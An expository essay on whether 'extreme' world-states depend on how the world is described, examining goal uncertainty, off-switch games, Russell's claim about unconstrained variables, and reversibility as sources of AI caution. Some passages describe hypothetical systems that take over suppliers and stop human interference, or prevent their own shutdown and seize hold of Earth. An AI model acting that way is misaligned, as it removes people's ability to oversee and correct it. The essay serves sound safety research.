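# Does what counts as an extreme world-state depend on how the world is described?

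## Why uncertainty about goals is expected to make AI systems cautious

Some AI safety researchers propose deliberately leaving an AI system uncertain about its goal, because the people who build it can rarely write down everything they want from it. They expect such a system to avoid drastic or unfamiliar outcomes, without needing a rule against each one, because it cannot tell how good those outcomes are. This requires the system to recognise drastic outcomes, which raises the question of whether it can identify an extreme state without being told which features of the world matter.

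One practical reason to hope that uncertainty about goals makes AI systems cautious is that this caution would not depend on the designer listing every possible failure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, unless its designer conveys a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. A designer can usually patch the objective against a particular failure once someone has found it, but there are too many possible failures to find in advance.

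### States, features and objectives

A world-state is a complete way the world could be, at the level of detail in the agent's model. A feature is a quantity or yes/no property that the agent computes from a state, such as the temperature of a room or the number of broken vases in it. The agent's representation is the set of features or coordinates it uses to describe states.

A reward function gives each state a number, with higher numbers for better states. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses a common simple form, r(s) = θ·f(s), where f(s) lists the feature values of state s and θ lists the weight of each feature. The agent knows f and has to learn θ. It starts with a prior over objectives, which is the probability it gives each possible reward function before it has any evidence about which is right. It then updates these probabilities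 on evidence, such as what people do, to get its posterior.

Suppose a program takes over the heating of a house. The family has always kept the house at about 20 degrees, with an old boiler that could hardly heat it further. The new boiler can reach 35. The program assigns a probability of one half to each of two reward functions, both of which fit the temperature record. On hypothesis A, the family likes 20 degrees best, and every degree away from it subtracts a point. On hypothesis B, warmer is always better, every degree above 20 adds a point, and the family didn't keep the house warmer only because of the old boiler's limits.

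### The argument and its premises

The argument for caution begins with the fact that an agent learns what people value from what they do, say and leave alone in the world as it is. The agent therefore has evidence about value near familiar states and little elsewhere.

Uncertainty therefore seems to grow with distance. Hypotheses A and B differ by one point at 20.5 degrees and by 30 at 35 degrees. Uncertainty grows this way in any reward function that adds up weighted features. For a given uncertainty about a weight, moving the feature ten times as far makes the agent ten times as unsure of the reward. *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)*, an essay that defends this kind of caution at length, makes the same point about scientific models in general, observing that practically every usable model has a limited region of validity. A value learner (a system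 that learns human preferences while acting on its best current guess about them) should therefore choose plans whose outcomes its physical models can predict and its model of human preferences can reliably evaluate.

Growing uncertainty alone does not make a system cautious. At 35 degrees, hypothesis A gives a reward of −15 and hypothesis B gives +15, for an average of zero. Both give zero at 20 degrees, so a program that maximises average reward has no reason to prefer either temperature. The argument also depends on the premise that uncertainty about unfamiliar states is mostly downside.

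The argument for this is that people have already improved their surroundings. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) point out in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* that chores are changes we want to make to our house, but most possible changes to a house are undesirable. The essay on value learners adds an analogy with a five-option multiple-choice test. Random guessing pulls any score towards 20%, which is much lower than a student who knows the material would get. Random interference with a city would similarly make it worse, moving it towards rubble.

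A sensible prior would reflect this. Suppose the heating program gives probability 0.1 to a hypothesis C, which agrees with A up to 30 degrees but assigns −100 to anything hotter, because somebody in the house would fall dangerously ill. A and B share the remaining 0.9 equally. The average at 35 degrees is now −10, so the program leaves the thermostat alone. Data gathered at 20 degrees can't distinguish C from A, so the reason for caution remains until the program learns something about hot houses. For an AI system with much more power than a thermostat, the corresponding hypotheses include outcomes as bad as human extinction, and even a small probability on them can outweigh a high average across the other hypotheses. The agent should therefore stay near familiar states, or learn more before leaving them, either by asking or by running a small, safe test.

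Some experimental evidence supports the part of the downside premise about surroundings. Shah and colleagues built small simulated worlds in which a robot sees only the state that a person, Alice, has left behind. In one, the robot must cross a room to a purple door, and nobody has mentioned the vase standing in the way. The vase is intact although Alice has been walking about, so the robot infers that she took care not to break it, and goes around it. In another, the robot finds apples in a basket and infers that it should pick more.

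The same experiments also show a limit. When the researchers moved the vase to a spot that Alice would never have passed, the robot could infer nothing from finding it intact. The algorithm gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walked straight through the vase. (This happens when the robot knows where Alice started. If it considers every starting point equally likely, some of her possible routes do run through the vase.) Because the algorithm settles on a single best-fitting set of weights, the robot acted as if vases didn't matter when it had no evidence either way. A system that kept its whole posterior would have stayed uncertain about vases and could have acted on that uncertainty, provided that "number of broken vases" was among its features. In these experiments the researchers supplied that feature by hand, which they call an unrealistic assumption.

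The model used by Marklund and colleagues supports the premise, even though random behaviour is safe in it. Their example is a humanoid robot running on an untrained network, which falls over and lies there, hardly changing the world. The dangerous case in their account is a superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward function, and so skilfully steers towards a world that may look nothing like ours. They assume that the great majority of outcomes are worth close to nothing and that the present world is worth considerably more. On those assumptions, a distant state reached by maximising the wrong objective is very probably a bad one, which is what the premise requires.

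The essay on value learners describes some exceptions, "hellish" states that are worse than what random interference would produce. One example is a minefield, which a few grenades thrown at random would make safer to cross. Such states should be rare, because it takes a capable opponent to create them. A more serious difficulty is that people's failure to bring about a state counts against it only if they could have reached it and judged it beforehand. The family never tried 23 degrees because the boiler could not reach that temperature. Many of the states that a very capable AI system could produce are similarly out of people's reach, so the fact that nobody has chosen them is no evidence that they are bad. For these states, the premise has to rest on the general claim that most arrangements of the world are poor.

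### Three mechanisms that could produce caution

Rohin Shah, first author on the vase experiments, likes the idea that people have already optimised their environment. *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2021) reports that this idea became the focus of Shah's PhD dissertation. Shah objects to the step from uncertainty to caution, which can conflate three mechanisms: correcting for the optimizer's curse, the value of information, and risk aversion. These mechanisms require different information about distance from the familiar.

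Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that if someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated, even when no individual estimate is biased. Suppose three options are all truly worth zero and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates will average about 0.85, so the chosen option will on average be worth about 0.85 less than estimated. The problem is much larger for an agent that searches through a million plans, because the largest of a million such errors averages almost five standard deviations.

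The remedy is to move each estimate towards what is typical. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler did this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats the options' true values as draws from a common distribution. If that distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation τ, and an estimate x has an error with standard deviation σ, the corrected estimate is x·τ²/(τ² + σ²). With τ = 1, a routine plan with an estimate of 2 and σ = 0.5 is corrected to 1.6, while an exotic plan with an estimate of 4 and σ = 2 is corrected to 0.8, so the routine plan ranks higher. But if σ = 1 for both plans, the corrected estimates are 1 and 2, and the exotic plan still ranks higher.

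So the correction changes the agent's choice only if it knows that some estimates are less reliable than others. Shah makes this point and admits to having no great ideas about where the differences in reliability should come from. The obvious candidate is distance from familiar states, so this mechanism needs a notion of distance, or a substitute for one, to keep an agent away from extreme states. A cruder remedy is to subtract a fixed number of standard deviations from every estimate, say five for a million plans. That also requires an error size for each plan, and it requires a count of how many plans are really different, since the errors in the estimates for heating the house to 35.0 degrees and to 35.1 are hardly independent.

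By contrast, nobody has to program in the value of information, because it comes with uncertainty about reward, as long as the agent can learn more before it commits itself. The usual setting is an assistance game, which *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines as a game between an assistant and a user who share a reward function that the assistant does not initially know. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for the version in which the two interact repeatedly.

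The simplest case is the off-switch game, which Rohin Shah explains in a newsletter on Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. A robot can take an action worth u, shut itself down for 0, or wait and let the human decide. A perfectly rational human allows the action when u is positive and stops it when u is negative, so waiting is worth the larger of u and 0. If the heating program faces this choice with only hypotheses A and B, at even odds, going to 35 degrees is worth 0 on average, the same as shutting down. Waiting is worth 7.5, because half the time the family says yes and gains 15 points.

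That calculation contains no measure of distance. The program asks because its hypotheses favor different actions, and it would ask about two ordinary brands of coffee for the same reason. It will not ask about an extreme state if all its hypotheses favor going there. In the off-switch game, more uncertainty about reward generally makes a robot more deferential, but a very uncertain robot is not much help. If the human makes mistakes, a robot that is fairly confident may go ahead without waiting.

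The agent's motive to ask also disappears once it has learned everything it can. It then maximises the average over whatever uncertainty remains, much as if it had always had a fixed objective. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Rohin Shah replies that this does harm only if the agent's beliefs about the reward are wrong by then, because an agent with correct beliefs will already know that people do not want to be killed. That seems right, but it makes the safety of the arrangement depend on the prior, which has to give the true objective, or something close to it, enough weight to survive the agent's learning.

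Under risk aversion, the designer builds in caution by making the agent score each plan pessimistically, for instance by the worst result that any plausible objective assigns to it. With A and B at even odds, an averaging program would rate 20 and 35 degrees equally. A worst-case program stays at 20, because the worst score there is 0, compared with −15 at 35. It needs no premise about the downside and no measure of distance, but it does need hypothesis A on its list. Without A, the same program would turn the heating up to 35.

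Shah doubts that explicit risk aversion is necessary in principle, though it might be worth having as a safety margin. The essay on value learners gives pessimism a larger role, but only under Knightian uncertainty, where the agent cannot trust its own probabilities. An agent that follows this advice has to notice when it is leaving the region where its models hold, so its caution again depends on a notion of distance.

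Shah's further reservation about all such proposals is that they describe how an agent should reason but not how to build one that does. The essay partly concedes this, since its author knew of no way to get everything the proposal requires from a deep neural network alone. It argues that a system unable to tell when its models have stopped applying could not do science reliably, and so would be less dangerous than people fear. That may hold for models that experiments can check. But a system could excel at physics and still be poor at recognizing the limits of its knowledge of human preferences.

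### Near, familiar, far outside

The premises rely on a few ordinary words, such as "familiar", that each presuppose a way of representing the world. A complete world-state never recurs. Tomorrow's house will differ from today's in details such as the position of dust, and nobody wants the heating program to stop working because of that. Tomorrow is familiar because it matches the past in certain features, and someone or something must have selected those features.

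Calling a state "near" or "far outside" also requires a scale for each feature and a rate for weighing a change in one feature against a change in another. In the heating example, degrees supplied the scale, and no such rate was needed because there was only one feature. Marklund and colleagues define outcomes as a countable set with no distances in it, but the diagram illustrating their idea places outcomes along a line so that nearby ones earn similar rewards.

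Shah and colleagues tested a policy that formalises "stay near the familiar" by penalising the distance between the current feature values and the starting ones. In the room with the vase it did well, because breaking the vase would have changed a feature. They then added a toy train running round a track and included its location among the features. The robot immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays where it is and so its location stops moving away from the starting value.

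## What "extreme" can mean, and which redescriptions each meaning survives

The robot that broke the toy train was following a rule that counts a state as extreme if it is far from the starting state. People also use the word in other ways. Suppose the program that runs the family's heating also controls the ventilation. A state of the house could be extreme because one variable, such as the airflow, is very high or very low. It could lie on the boundary of the feasible region (the set of states the equipment can bring about), as it does when the fan runs at full power, or at a corner of that region, with fan and boiler both at full power. It could be far from the normal state by some measure of distance. It could be rare, because the house has seldom been in it, or novel, because the house never has. Or it could be much better or worse for the family than the present state.

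The same state can be extreme in one of these senses and ordinary in another. With the old boiler, 20 degrees was the most normal temperature in the house and also very close to the highest the boiler could reach. The new boiler raised the maximum to 35 degrees, so 20 was no longer near the limit, though nothing about living at 20 degrees had changed.

A state can also be disastrous without any variable having an unusual value. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a railway junction where an AI system controls two switches, each of which sends a train straight on or makes it turn. Both positions are routine. People rate the four combinations 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, with 0 for the one in which both trains turn and collide. An agent that checked each switch separately for extreme values would not flag the combination that causes the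 crash.

### Four kinds of redescription

A monotone rescaling replaces a variable with a continuous function of it that always rises or always falls, such as its logarithm or reciprocal. An affine change multiplies variables by constants and adds constants, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. It can also mix variables, for instance by replacing two airflows with their sum and difference. A continuous invertible change can bend and stretch the whole space of states, as long as it loses no information and keeps neighbouring states together in both directions. All three are reparametrizations, meaning invertible changes of coordinates. Coarse-graining, by contrast, merges states and loses information, for example by dropping a variable or recording only "warm" or "cold".

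In the table, "yes" means that a state keeps its status under every change of that kind, and "no" means that some of those changes alter its status.

| Meaning of "extreme" | Monotone rescaling of each variable | Affine change | Continuous invertible change | Coarse-graining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One variable at the high or low end of its range | Yes | Only if variables stay unmixed | Only if variables stay unmixed | Only if the variable remains |
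| On the boundary of the feasible region | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| At a corner of the feasible region | No | Yes | No | No |
| Far from the normal state | No | No | No | No |
| Rare (the state has seldom occurred) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Novel (the state has never occurred) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Much better or worse than now | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if merged states are equally good |

Rarity and novelty depend on counts, so they survive every redescription except a change in which states are merged. If the house has been in a certain set of states on 12 of the last 1,000 days, renaming those states doesn't change the count. (Probability density, which people often use to measure rarity, does change with the coordinates.) But a count of exact states is useless to a cautious agent, because complete states never recur and every new state counts as novel. If the program records only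 whether the house is between 0 and 40 degrees, hardly any state is novel. The counts become informative only after someone has decided which states to merge.

Renaming a state doesn't change its value, but an agent that is unsure of its objective doesn't know what that value is. It has to decide which objectives to take seriously before it can use the size of a change in value as a warning sign.

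### Distances in a ventilation system

Engineers measure ventilation in air changes per hour, the number of times per hour the system supplies a room's volume of fresh air. Suppose the normal rate in the house is 1. In state A the rate is 5, and in state B it is 0.2. The program could equally well record the residence time, the average number of hours air stays in the room, which equals 1 divided by the rate. It could also record the natural logarithm of the rate.

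| Variable | Normal | A | B | Distance of A from normal | Distance of B from normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate (air changes per hour) | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Residence time (hours) | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Logarithm of the rate | 0 | 1.61 | −1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

All three variables carry the same information. Yet A is five times as far from normal as B when measured by the rate, B is five times as far as A by residence time, and the two are equally far by the logarithm. A program told to stay within 2 units of normal would avoid A if it used the rate, B if it used residence time, and neither if it used the logarithm.

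All of these scales are reasonable. The heat that escapes with the air is roughly proportional to the rate, so the rate suits somebody worried about the heating bill. The carbon dioxide people breathe out builds up in proportion to the residence time, so residence time suits somebody worried about stale air. Choosing a scale therefore means assuming something about what matters to the family, which the program was supposed to treat as uncertain.

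Many other scales are possible besides these three. For any two positive numbers a and b, some increasing function of the rate equals 0 at the normal rate, a at state A and −b at state B, so rescaling can give the two states any positive distances from normal. With a single variable, rescaling preserves only the order of the states. That order determines which of two states is further from normal if both are on the same side of it, but not if they are on opposite sides. For example, a rate of 5 is further from the normal rate of 1 than a rate of 3 is on every monotone scale, because 3 lies between 1 and 5.

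With several variables, even a change of units can reverse a ranking. Suppose one state of the house is 3 degrees Celsius warmer than normal and another is 4 percentage points more humid. If the program adds up the differences as plain numbers, the humid state is further from normal. If it switches to Fahrenheit, the warm state's difference becomes 5.4 degrees, so the warm state is further from normal.

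### Boundaries and corners

Whether a state is on the boundary of the feasible region depends much less on the description. NPTEL's *Corollary 41.5 (Invariance of domain)* (2012) gives the relevant theorem: a continuous invertible map between two regions of n-dimensional space, whose inverse is also continuous, sends interior points to interior points. An interior point is one with some room to move in every direction. Since the inverse map has the same property, points on the edge of the region stay on the edge. If 0.2 and 5 are the lowest and highest rates the fan can produce, A and B are boundary states whether the description uses rate, residence time or logarithm.

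The theorem requires the same number of coordinates before and after the change. If the program records the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, the possible readings form a line segment in a plane. From every point on the segment, some directions in the plane lead off it, so every temperature looks like a boundary state. The definition in nLab, an online mathematics reference, avoids this by using only the region itself. A point is interior if a patch of the region around it can be mapped continuously and invertibly onto an open piece of n-dimensional space, where n is the number of independent variables.

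Dropping a variable can hide that a state is on the boundary. On a disc of radius 1, the point at the very top is on the boundary, but if we keep only the horizontal coordinate, it maps to 0, the middle of the range from −1 to 1. Dropping a variable can't make an interior state look like a boundary state, because a state with room to move in every direction still has room when we ignore one of them. An agent whose model simplifies only by dropping variables can therefore mistake a boundary state for an ordinary one, but not the reverse.

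"Extreme" in the sense of being a corner survives fewer redescriptions. *LP Formulation and Geometry*, a chapter of course notes on optimisation, defines an extreme point of a convex region as one that isn't a mixture of two other points in the region. (A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.) A polygon's extreme points are its corners, and a disc's are all the points on its edge. Affine changes preserve extreme points because they preserve mixtures. For example, the point halfway between two states stays halfway between them.

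Other continuous changes don't. For example, the square with corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) becomes a disc if we keep its centre fixed and multiply every other point (a, b) by the larger of |a| and |b|, divided by √(a² + b²). The corner (1, 1) moves to about (0.71, 0.71), while (1, 0), the middle of a side, stays where it was. Only the first of these points was a corner of the square, but both are extreme points of the disc, and nothing in the disc's shape distinguishes them.

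### Russell's claim about unconstrained variables

Boundaries and corners matter to AI safety because of a well-known claim in Stuart Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). Russell wrote that a system optimising an objective that depends on only k of the n variables in its world "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which may be highly undesirable if people care about one of them.

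The If Anyone Builds It web page *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, which accompanies a book about superintelligence, connects this claim to the fundamental theorem of linear programming. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of variables within limits on weighted sums of the same variables, so the region they allow has flat sides. By the theorem, if the region has a corner and the problem has an optimal solution, at least one corner is optimal.

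The proof in *LP Formulation and Geometry* begins with the set of all optimal states, which also has flat sides and a corner. Suppose that corner were a mixture of two other feasible states. The objective's value at the corner would then be the same mixture of its values at those two states. Neither value can exceed the optimum, so both must equal it, and both states must be optimal. But a corner of the optimal set can't be a mixture of two other optimal states, so the corner must also be a corner of the feasible region.

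MIT's *Week 2 Lecture Notes* give the exact condition, that the region contains no straight line running to infinity both ways. Then, for every linear objective, either the objective can improve without limit or some corner is optimal. The theorem guarantees only that a corner is among the best states, and an optimiser may settle on a different one. The notes also consider an objective that is zero everywhere, which makes all feasible states equally good. *If Anyone Builds It* overstates Russell's conclusion by treating it as certain in the linear case. Ties between best states are especially likely for the variables Russell had in mind, since the objective doesn't depend on them.

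Suppose a farm uses x units of water a day for its crops and y units for a pond, and an AI system's objective is to maximise x. If the crops and the pond have separate supplies of up to 10 units each, the system sets x to 10, and every possible value of y is equally good by its objective. If they share a single supply, so that x + y can't exceed 10, the only optimal state is x = 10 and y = 0. The pond dries out because the crops can use its water. Russell's claim depends on this kind of competition for resources.

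Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version that doesn't require flat sides. They describe the world by attributes that people want more of, each with a lowest possible value, and assume that increasing any attribute uses up some of a common resource. The system's objective omits at least one attribute and rises with each one it includes. If optimisation settles on a state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest value there. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resource to raise an included one, and score higher on its objective.

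Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that such a state need not even be suboptimal. In an example from Neth, *Against Proxy Optimization*, whether maximising a proxy makes the world worse depends on the starting point. The world contains happiness x and beauty y, both at least zero, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. People value the sum x + y. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A system that maximises x alone ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If the world started at (3, 3), the total has fallen from 6 to 4.25. If it started at (2, 2), the total has risen slightly, from 4 to 4.25, even though beauty is now at its minimum.

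The best state in this example is also on the boundary, as it must be whenever people want more of everything and resources are limited. The starting states (2, 2) and (3, 3) are in the interior. An agent that kept away from the boundary would avoid the world without beauty but would also rule out the state people like most.

### Russell's claim after a change of variables

Suppose that on the farm with a shared supply, half the water given to the crops seeps into the ground, and all the water given to the pond eventually does. The amount reaching the ground is then w = y + x/2. Somebody who knows x and w can work out y, so (x, w) describes the farm as fully as (x, y). The objective still depends on x alone, so w is the unconstrained variable. At the optimum, w is 5, which is the middle of its range from 0 to 10.

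The pond is as dry as before, but the unconstrained variable no longer has an extreme value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't apply to this description, because the theorem requires each attribute to have a fixed lowest value, and here the lowest possible w rises with x. The system's choice, now (10, 5), is still a corner of the feasible region, which in the new coordinates is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 5) and (0, 10).

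A curved rescaling removes that distinction too. If we describe the farm by u = √x and v = √y, the limit becomes u² + v² ≤ 10, and the triangle becomes a quarter of a disc. The even split of the water, with 5 units each, moves from the middle of a straight side to an arc where every point is an extreme point, so it is now an extreme point like the state with the dry pond. The system still picks the same state, and both states are still on the boundary.

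Merging states can remove even more. A program that records only total water use can't distinguish the dry pond from the even split, because the total is 10 in both cases. A program that records only x, the only quantity its objective depends on, has no variable for the pond. It would register only an unusually large amount of water for the crops.

Russell's claim still has content. The attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model are the sources of value for people, so human preferences already determine the coordinates. If people care about ponds, the relevant variable is y, not w. But an agent that relies on its uncertainty to stay cautious can't recognise extreme states this way, because it has no reliable list of what people care about.

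A complete list of attributes wouldn't be sufficient either. If the farm's system maximises x + y/10, its objective includes the pond, but the best state is still x = 10 and y = 0. More generally, Cross and colleagues prove that in a bounded feasible region, any state where no attribute can rise without another falling maximises some objective that increases with every attribute. Their example is a restaurant's AI system whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but whose best plan sacrifices satisfaction completely. They leave open how likely training is to produce such an objective.

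The same paper also shows that optimisation can lead to a terrible state in the interior. Cross and colleagues construct a bad objective by taking people's true values and adding a very narrow spike at the state people value least. The altered objective can agree with the true one almost everywhere, but a powerful optimiser will head for the spike, which can be anywhere in the region. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that results like the linear theorem will hold more widely, since many optimisation problems resemble linear ones. That is plausible where a system is trying to get more of something that takes resources to get. But an agent that avoids only boundary states could still end up in a terrible interior state if its objective peaks there.

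### How bad the extreme state is

The harm from an extreme state also depends partly on how the utility function is written. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete objective pushes people's utility below any given level if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The main condition is that, for each level of utility, the states that reach it within the resource limit form a closed and bounded set, even ignoring the attributes' lower limits.

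Neth objects that this rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value. For example, replacing a utility u with 1/(1 + e^(−u)) puts every value between 0 and 1. The ranking of states stays the same, but the theorem about unlimited losses no longer applies. The relative sizes of ordinary changes also shift. The steps from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 4 are equal on the original scale, but they become about 0.23 and 0.03 on the new one.

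Compressing the value scale unevenly changes the preferences of an agent choosing between gambles, because it alters which risks are worth taking. Decision theorists usually allow only changes of unit and zero point, which preserve the ratio between two changes in value. Under that convention, one loss can be twice as large as another, but "a loss of more than 100" has no definite meaning because the choice of unit is arbitrary.

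Neth proposes a weaker condition, that some attribute missing from the objective is above its minimum today and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. The condition still holds under any transformation that keeps the ranking of states, and it implies that completely optimising the incomplete objective eventually leaves people worse off than they started. A cautious agent might do better to ask whether a state could be worse than the present than whether it is extreme, though it would still need some idea of which attributes could be missing.

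### An ordinary output with an unusual variance

A natural response to Russell is to give the system a modest target, so that it has no reason to push anything to its limit. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, has argued that this can fail too. Suppose a system runs a factory that makes v widgets, and its reward is −(v − 15)². Fifteen widgets is an ordinary output. But random events make v uncertain, so the system maximises the average reward, which works out as

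−Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²,

where E[v] is the average output and Var(v) is its variance, the average squared distance from that average. The system can do well on the second term by running the factory normally. To do well on the first, it has to push the variance as close to zero as it can.

Suppose the factory, run normally, averages exactly 15 widgets with a standard deviation of 2. The expected reward is −4. If the system builds a lot of spare capacity, takes over its suppliers and stops people from interfering, it might reduce the standard deviation to 0.1 and raise the expected reward to −0.01. It would prefer this plan even if the average output drifted to 16, because the expected reward would be −1.01, which is still higher than −4.

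Whether the outcome looks extreme depends on what the observer records. Someone who counts widgets sees about 15, as the designer intended. Someone who also tracks the variance sees it fall from 4 to 0.01, close to the lowest possible value. Someone who tracks precision, the reciprocal of the variance, sees it rise from 0.25 to 100. Variance is easy to leave off a list of features because it is a property of a plan or a long run of days, not of the factory at any one moment.

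The argument raises a difficulty for proposals that rely on caution. Armstrong notes that any reward with its peak at 15 has to penalise spread around that point, so the incentive isn't specific to the square. An agent that scores plans pessimistically has a similar reason to control its surroundings whenever control makes the worst outcomes less likely. It will refrain from taking control only if the takeover itself is a loss under some of the objectives it considers.

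### Reversibility as a substitute

*AGI is likely to be cautious*, an essay on an AI safety forum, disputes Russell's claim on different grounds. It argues that optimisers choose extreme values only when they know their environment perfectly. An AI system maximising paperclips would still have a lot to learn about the universe. Unknown physics could make its first plan poor, or a distant rival could notice its power output and destroy it. The system would therefore gather knowledge first and hesitate to do anything it couldn't undo.

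The paperclip maker is certain of its goal, so this is caution about facts. But the same reasoning applies to an agent unsure of its goal, because keeping its options open lets it change course when it learns what people want.

The essay later concedes that the idea of extreme values for unconstrained variables "isn't very well defined" and suggests reversibility instead. A cautious agent would prefer states from which it can return. Reversibility is better in one respect because it survives every reparametrization. Whether some sequence of actions leads back from one state to another doesn't depend on the units or coordinates used to describe them. The ventilation program can return from both A and B by turning a dial, whichever of the three scales it uses.

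Reversibility doesn't survive coarse-graining, however. The essay acknowledges that the universe as a whole probably never returns to exactly the same state, so an agent has to consider a restricted description, such as one part of space or one scale of matter. At that level, it can piece a broken glass back together. Everything then depends on the restriction. If the farm refills its pond a year later, the change was reversible in terms of the water level and irreversible in terms of the fish that lived there. Merging more states makes more actions count as reversible, and an agent with a sufficiently crude description could undo almost anything. (Related proposals measure which goals an agent can still attain after it acts.)

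The essay expresses doubt that this kind of caution would make human survival more likely. A capable system could record everyone's DNA, or find some other way to restore what it had destroyed, and so treat the elimination of humanity as reversible. It would not be reversible under a description that includes the people who died.

Several commenters were unconvinced for other reasons. One pointed out that Russell's claim follows from optimisation theory, which the essay hadn't addressed, and that the search for information might itself push variables to extremes. Another said that a system seeking information about the distant universe would have reason to use a good part of the Earth's resources to build a telescope, and to prevent anyone from shutting it down in the meantime. A commenter also observed that an unbreakable hold over the Earth isn't extreme by cosmic standards. A strong enough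 system could establish one without killing anybody, then take its time deciding whether killing people would be a mistake.

The author accepted the objection about optimisation theory, but replied that the classical theory lets the optimiser set a variable to any value regardless of its history. Real actions can permanently close off other states, as an action that dropped the Earth into a black hole would. An agent that doesn't know its environment should therefore learn about it through a model where possible, and run only the experiments that keep its later choices open. This is a good reason to value reversibility, but it doesn't show that reversible states are the moderate ones. The author suspected that variables are more often irreversible at extreme values, but called this the most "handwavy" part of the argument.

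## How a prior over objectives decides which states look risky

An agent that is unsure of its objective might not need a definition of "extreme". It could compare how its candidate objectives rate a state and treat a large difference as the warning sign. The heating program's two hypotheses, for example, gave very different ratings to 35 degrees. But the size of the difference depends on which objectives the agent considers and how probable it thinks each one is, and designers usually build those objectives from features.

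### The spread of reward in the ventilation system

Suppose the ventilation program models the reward for a state as w(x − 1), where x is the ventilation rate and w is an unknown weight. The normal rate of 1 then has a reward of 0 whatever w is. The program's prior over w is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it assigns equal probability to the family wanting more air and wanting less.

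The average reward is 0 in every state, but the reward's standard deviation is |x − 1|. When x is the rate, this is 4 in state A, where the rate is 5, and 0.8 in state B, where the rate is 0.2. A program that subtracts one standard deviation from each average as a precaution would score A at −4 and B at −0.8, so it would treat A as riskier. If the designer uses residence time for x instead, the scores swap and the program would treat B as riskier.

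| Feature in the reward function | Spread at A | Spread at B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 4 | 0.8 |
| Residence time | 0.8 | 4 |
| Logarithm of the rate | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Rate and residence time, with independent weights | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The first three rows repeat the distances from normal on the three scales, because the spread is the distance multiplied by the standard deviation of the weight. In the last row the variances add, giving 4² + 0.8² = 16.64, whose square root is about 4.1. The tie that makes using both features look like a fair compromise depends on the program being equally unsure of both weights. If it is twice as unsure about residence time, the spread is 4.3 at A and 8.0 at B.

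Renaming the states isn't what causes the change. A reward of w(x − 1) in terms of the rate is w(1/t − 1) in terms of the residence time t, and a program that translated its prior in this way would have the same spread in every state as before. The numbers differ because the designer attached the same simple recipe, a normally distributed weight times a feature, to a different feature, and so gave the program a different set of reward functions to be unsure about. (Some statisticians have tried to construct priors that favour no description in particular.)

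With several features, let Σ be the matrix of variances and covariances of the weights. The variance of the difference in reward between a state s and the normal state s₀ is then

(f(s) − f(s₀))ᵀ Σ (f(s) − f(s₀)).

This is a squared distance between the two states, in which Σ sets how much a difference in one feature counts relative to a difference in another. So uncertainty about reward does grow with distance, but the prior defines that distance.

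The same holds when the reward isn't a weighted sum. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions in which a formula called the kernel gives the covariance between the function's values at any two points. *Reinforcement Learning Techniques for the Optimization of Target Polarization in Nuclear Physics* (2026) calls such models distance-aware because they can detect inputs far from their training data, and notes that the choice of kernel governs this behaviour.

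Suppose the ventilation program uses the kernel exp(−d²/8), where d is the difference between two rates, and the reward at the normal rate is known exactly. The remaining variance at distance d is 1 − exp(−d²/4), which is 0.15 at B, 0.98 at A and 1.00 at a rate of 50. A rate of 50 air changes an hour would therefore look hardly riskier than 5, whereas under the linear prior the spread is twelve times as large at 50 as at 5. If the same kernel were applied to residence time, B would be the uncertain state.

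### Treating a designed reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed an influential way for an agent to update such a prior. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She is thinking of places with dirt, grass and a target. The robot later meets lava, which her reward function doesn't penalise. If it took the function literally, it would drive straight through the lava.

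Their robot instead treats Alice's function as evidence of what she wants, and interprets it in the light of the environment she had in mind. It works out how it would behave in that training environment if it followed her weights, and records the average feature totals of that behaviour as φ̃. For any candidate set of true weights w, the behaviour is worth w·φ̃. The robot assumes that Alice was more likely to write a reward function the better the resulting behaviour would be by her true weights. Bayes' rule then gives

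P(w | designed reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the prior, β expresses how good Alice is at designing rewards, and Z(w) adds up the exponential term over all the reward functions she could have written.

No path through the training environment crosses lava, so every path has a lava total of zero, and the lava weight affects neither w·φ̃ nor Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as the prior. Alice's function gives no information about lava, so the robot correctly stays as unsure about it as the prior made it. If the prior confidently put the lava weight near zero, the robot would have no reason to avoid lava.

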